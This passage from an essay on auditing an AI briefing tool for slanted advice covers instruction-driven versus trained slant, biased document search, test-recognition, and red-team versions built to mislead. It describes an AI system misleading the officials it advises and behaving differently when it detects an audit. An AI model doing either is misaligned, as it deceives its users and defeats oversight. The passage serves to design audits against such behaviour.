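| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +50 | −50 | 50 | 0 |
| +50 | +50 | 0 | 50 |
| +50 | +10 | 20 | 30 |

In the first row, the tool selects whatever its operator wants, and the remedy is to control or publish the instructions. In the second, the instructions make no difference. The slant could come from training or from the documents, and the auditor could investigate by rewriting the adverse documents in the style of the favourable ones. The third row combines both patterns, and removing the instructions would fix less than half of the problem.

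If the auditor can't change the instructions, she can use paired questions, as Finnveden also suggests. She could ask about a lease to the supplier's business partner and then about the same lease to a stranger.

### What the audit misses

Because the auditor supplied the file, the test doesn't measure how the tool searches. To measure that, she could hide the important documents in an archive of several thousand, let the tool search it, and record what it opens. Suppose the tool finds nine of the ten favourable documents and four of the ten adverse ones, then shows everything it found. An audit that compared the briefing only with the documents the tool had gathered would find no slant, but the full test would find a gap of 50 percentage points between the shares of favourable and adverse documents shown. Even this test covers only the archive, because nobody has a complete list of what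 the tool could have found on the open internet.

The tool may also behave differently during a test. Models increasingly recognise tests, and an operator could give auditors a more balanced version. A test case about an invented port, with exactly ten strong documents on each side, might be easy to spot. It would be better to use real files from decisions the ministry has already made, submit them through ordinary staff accounts at irregular times, and compare the results with a sample of the briefings ministers received. A large difference would itself be worth reporting. No difference would be fairly good evidence against a crude trick by the operator, but a capable system might still recognise the test from a clue the auditor had missed.

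Finnveden proposes that researchers test whether people get better or worse at answering questions on a subject after talking to the AI about related matters. This test doesn't require counting documents. If officials who used the port tool knew less about strike risks than officials who had skimmed the file themselves, the tool would probably be misleading them, whether through its searches, its choice of documents or the order it presented them in.

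He also suggests having a team make an AI as subtly misleading as possible, to see whether the people it advises notice. An auditor could test her own methods in the same way, by asking colleagues to prepare five slanted versions of the port tool and five fair ones without telling her which were which. If she caught only two of the five slanted versions, the supplier's clean result would be weak evidence that its tool was fair.
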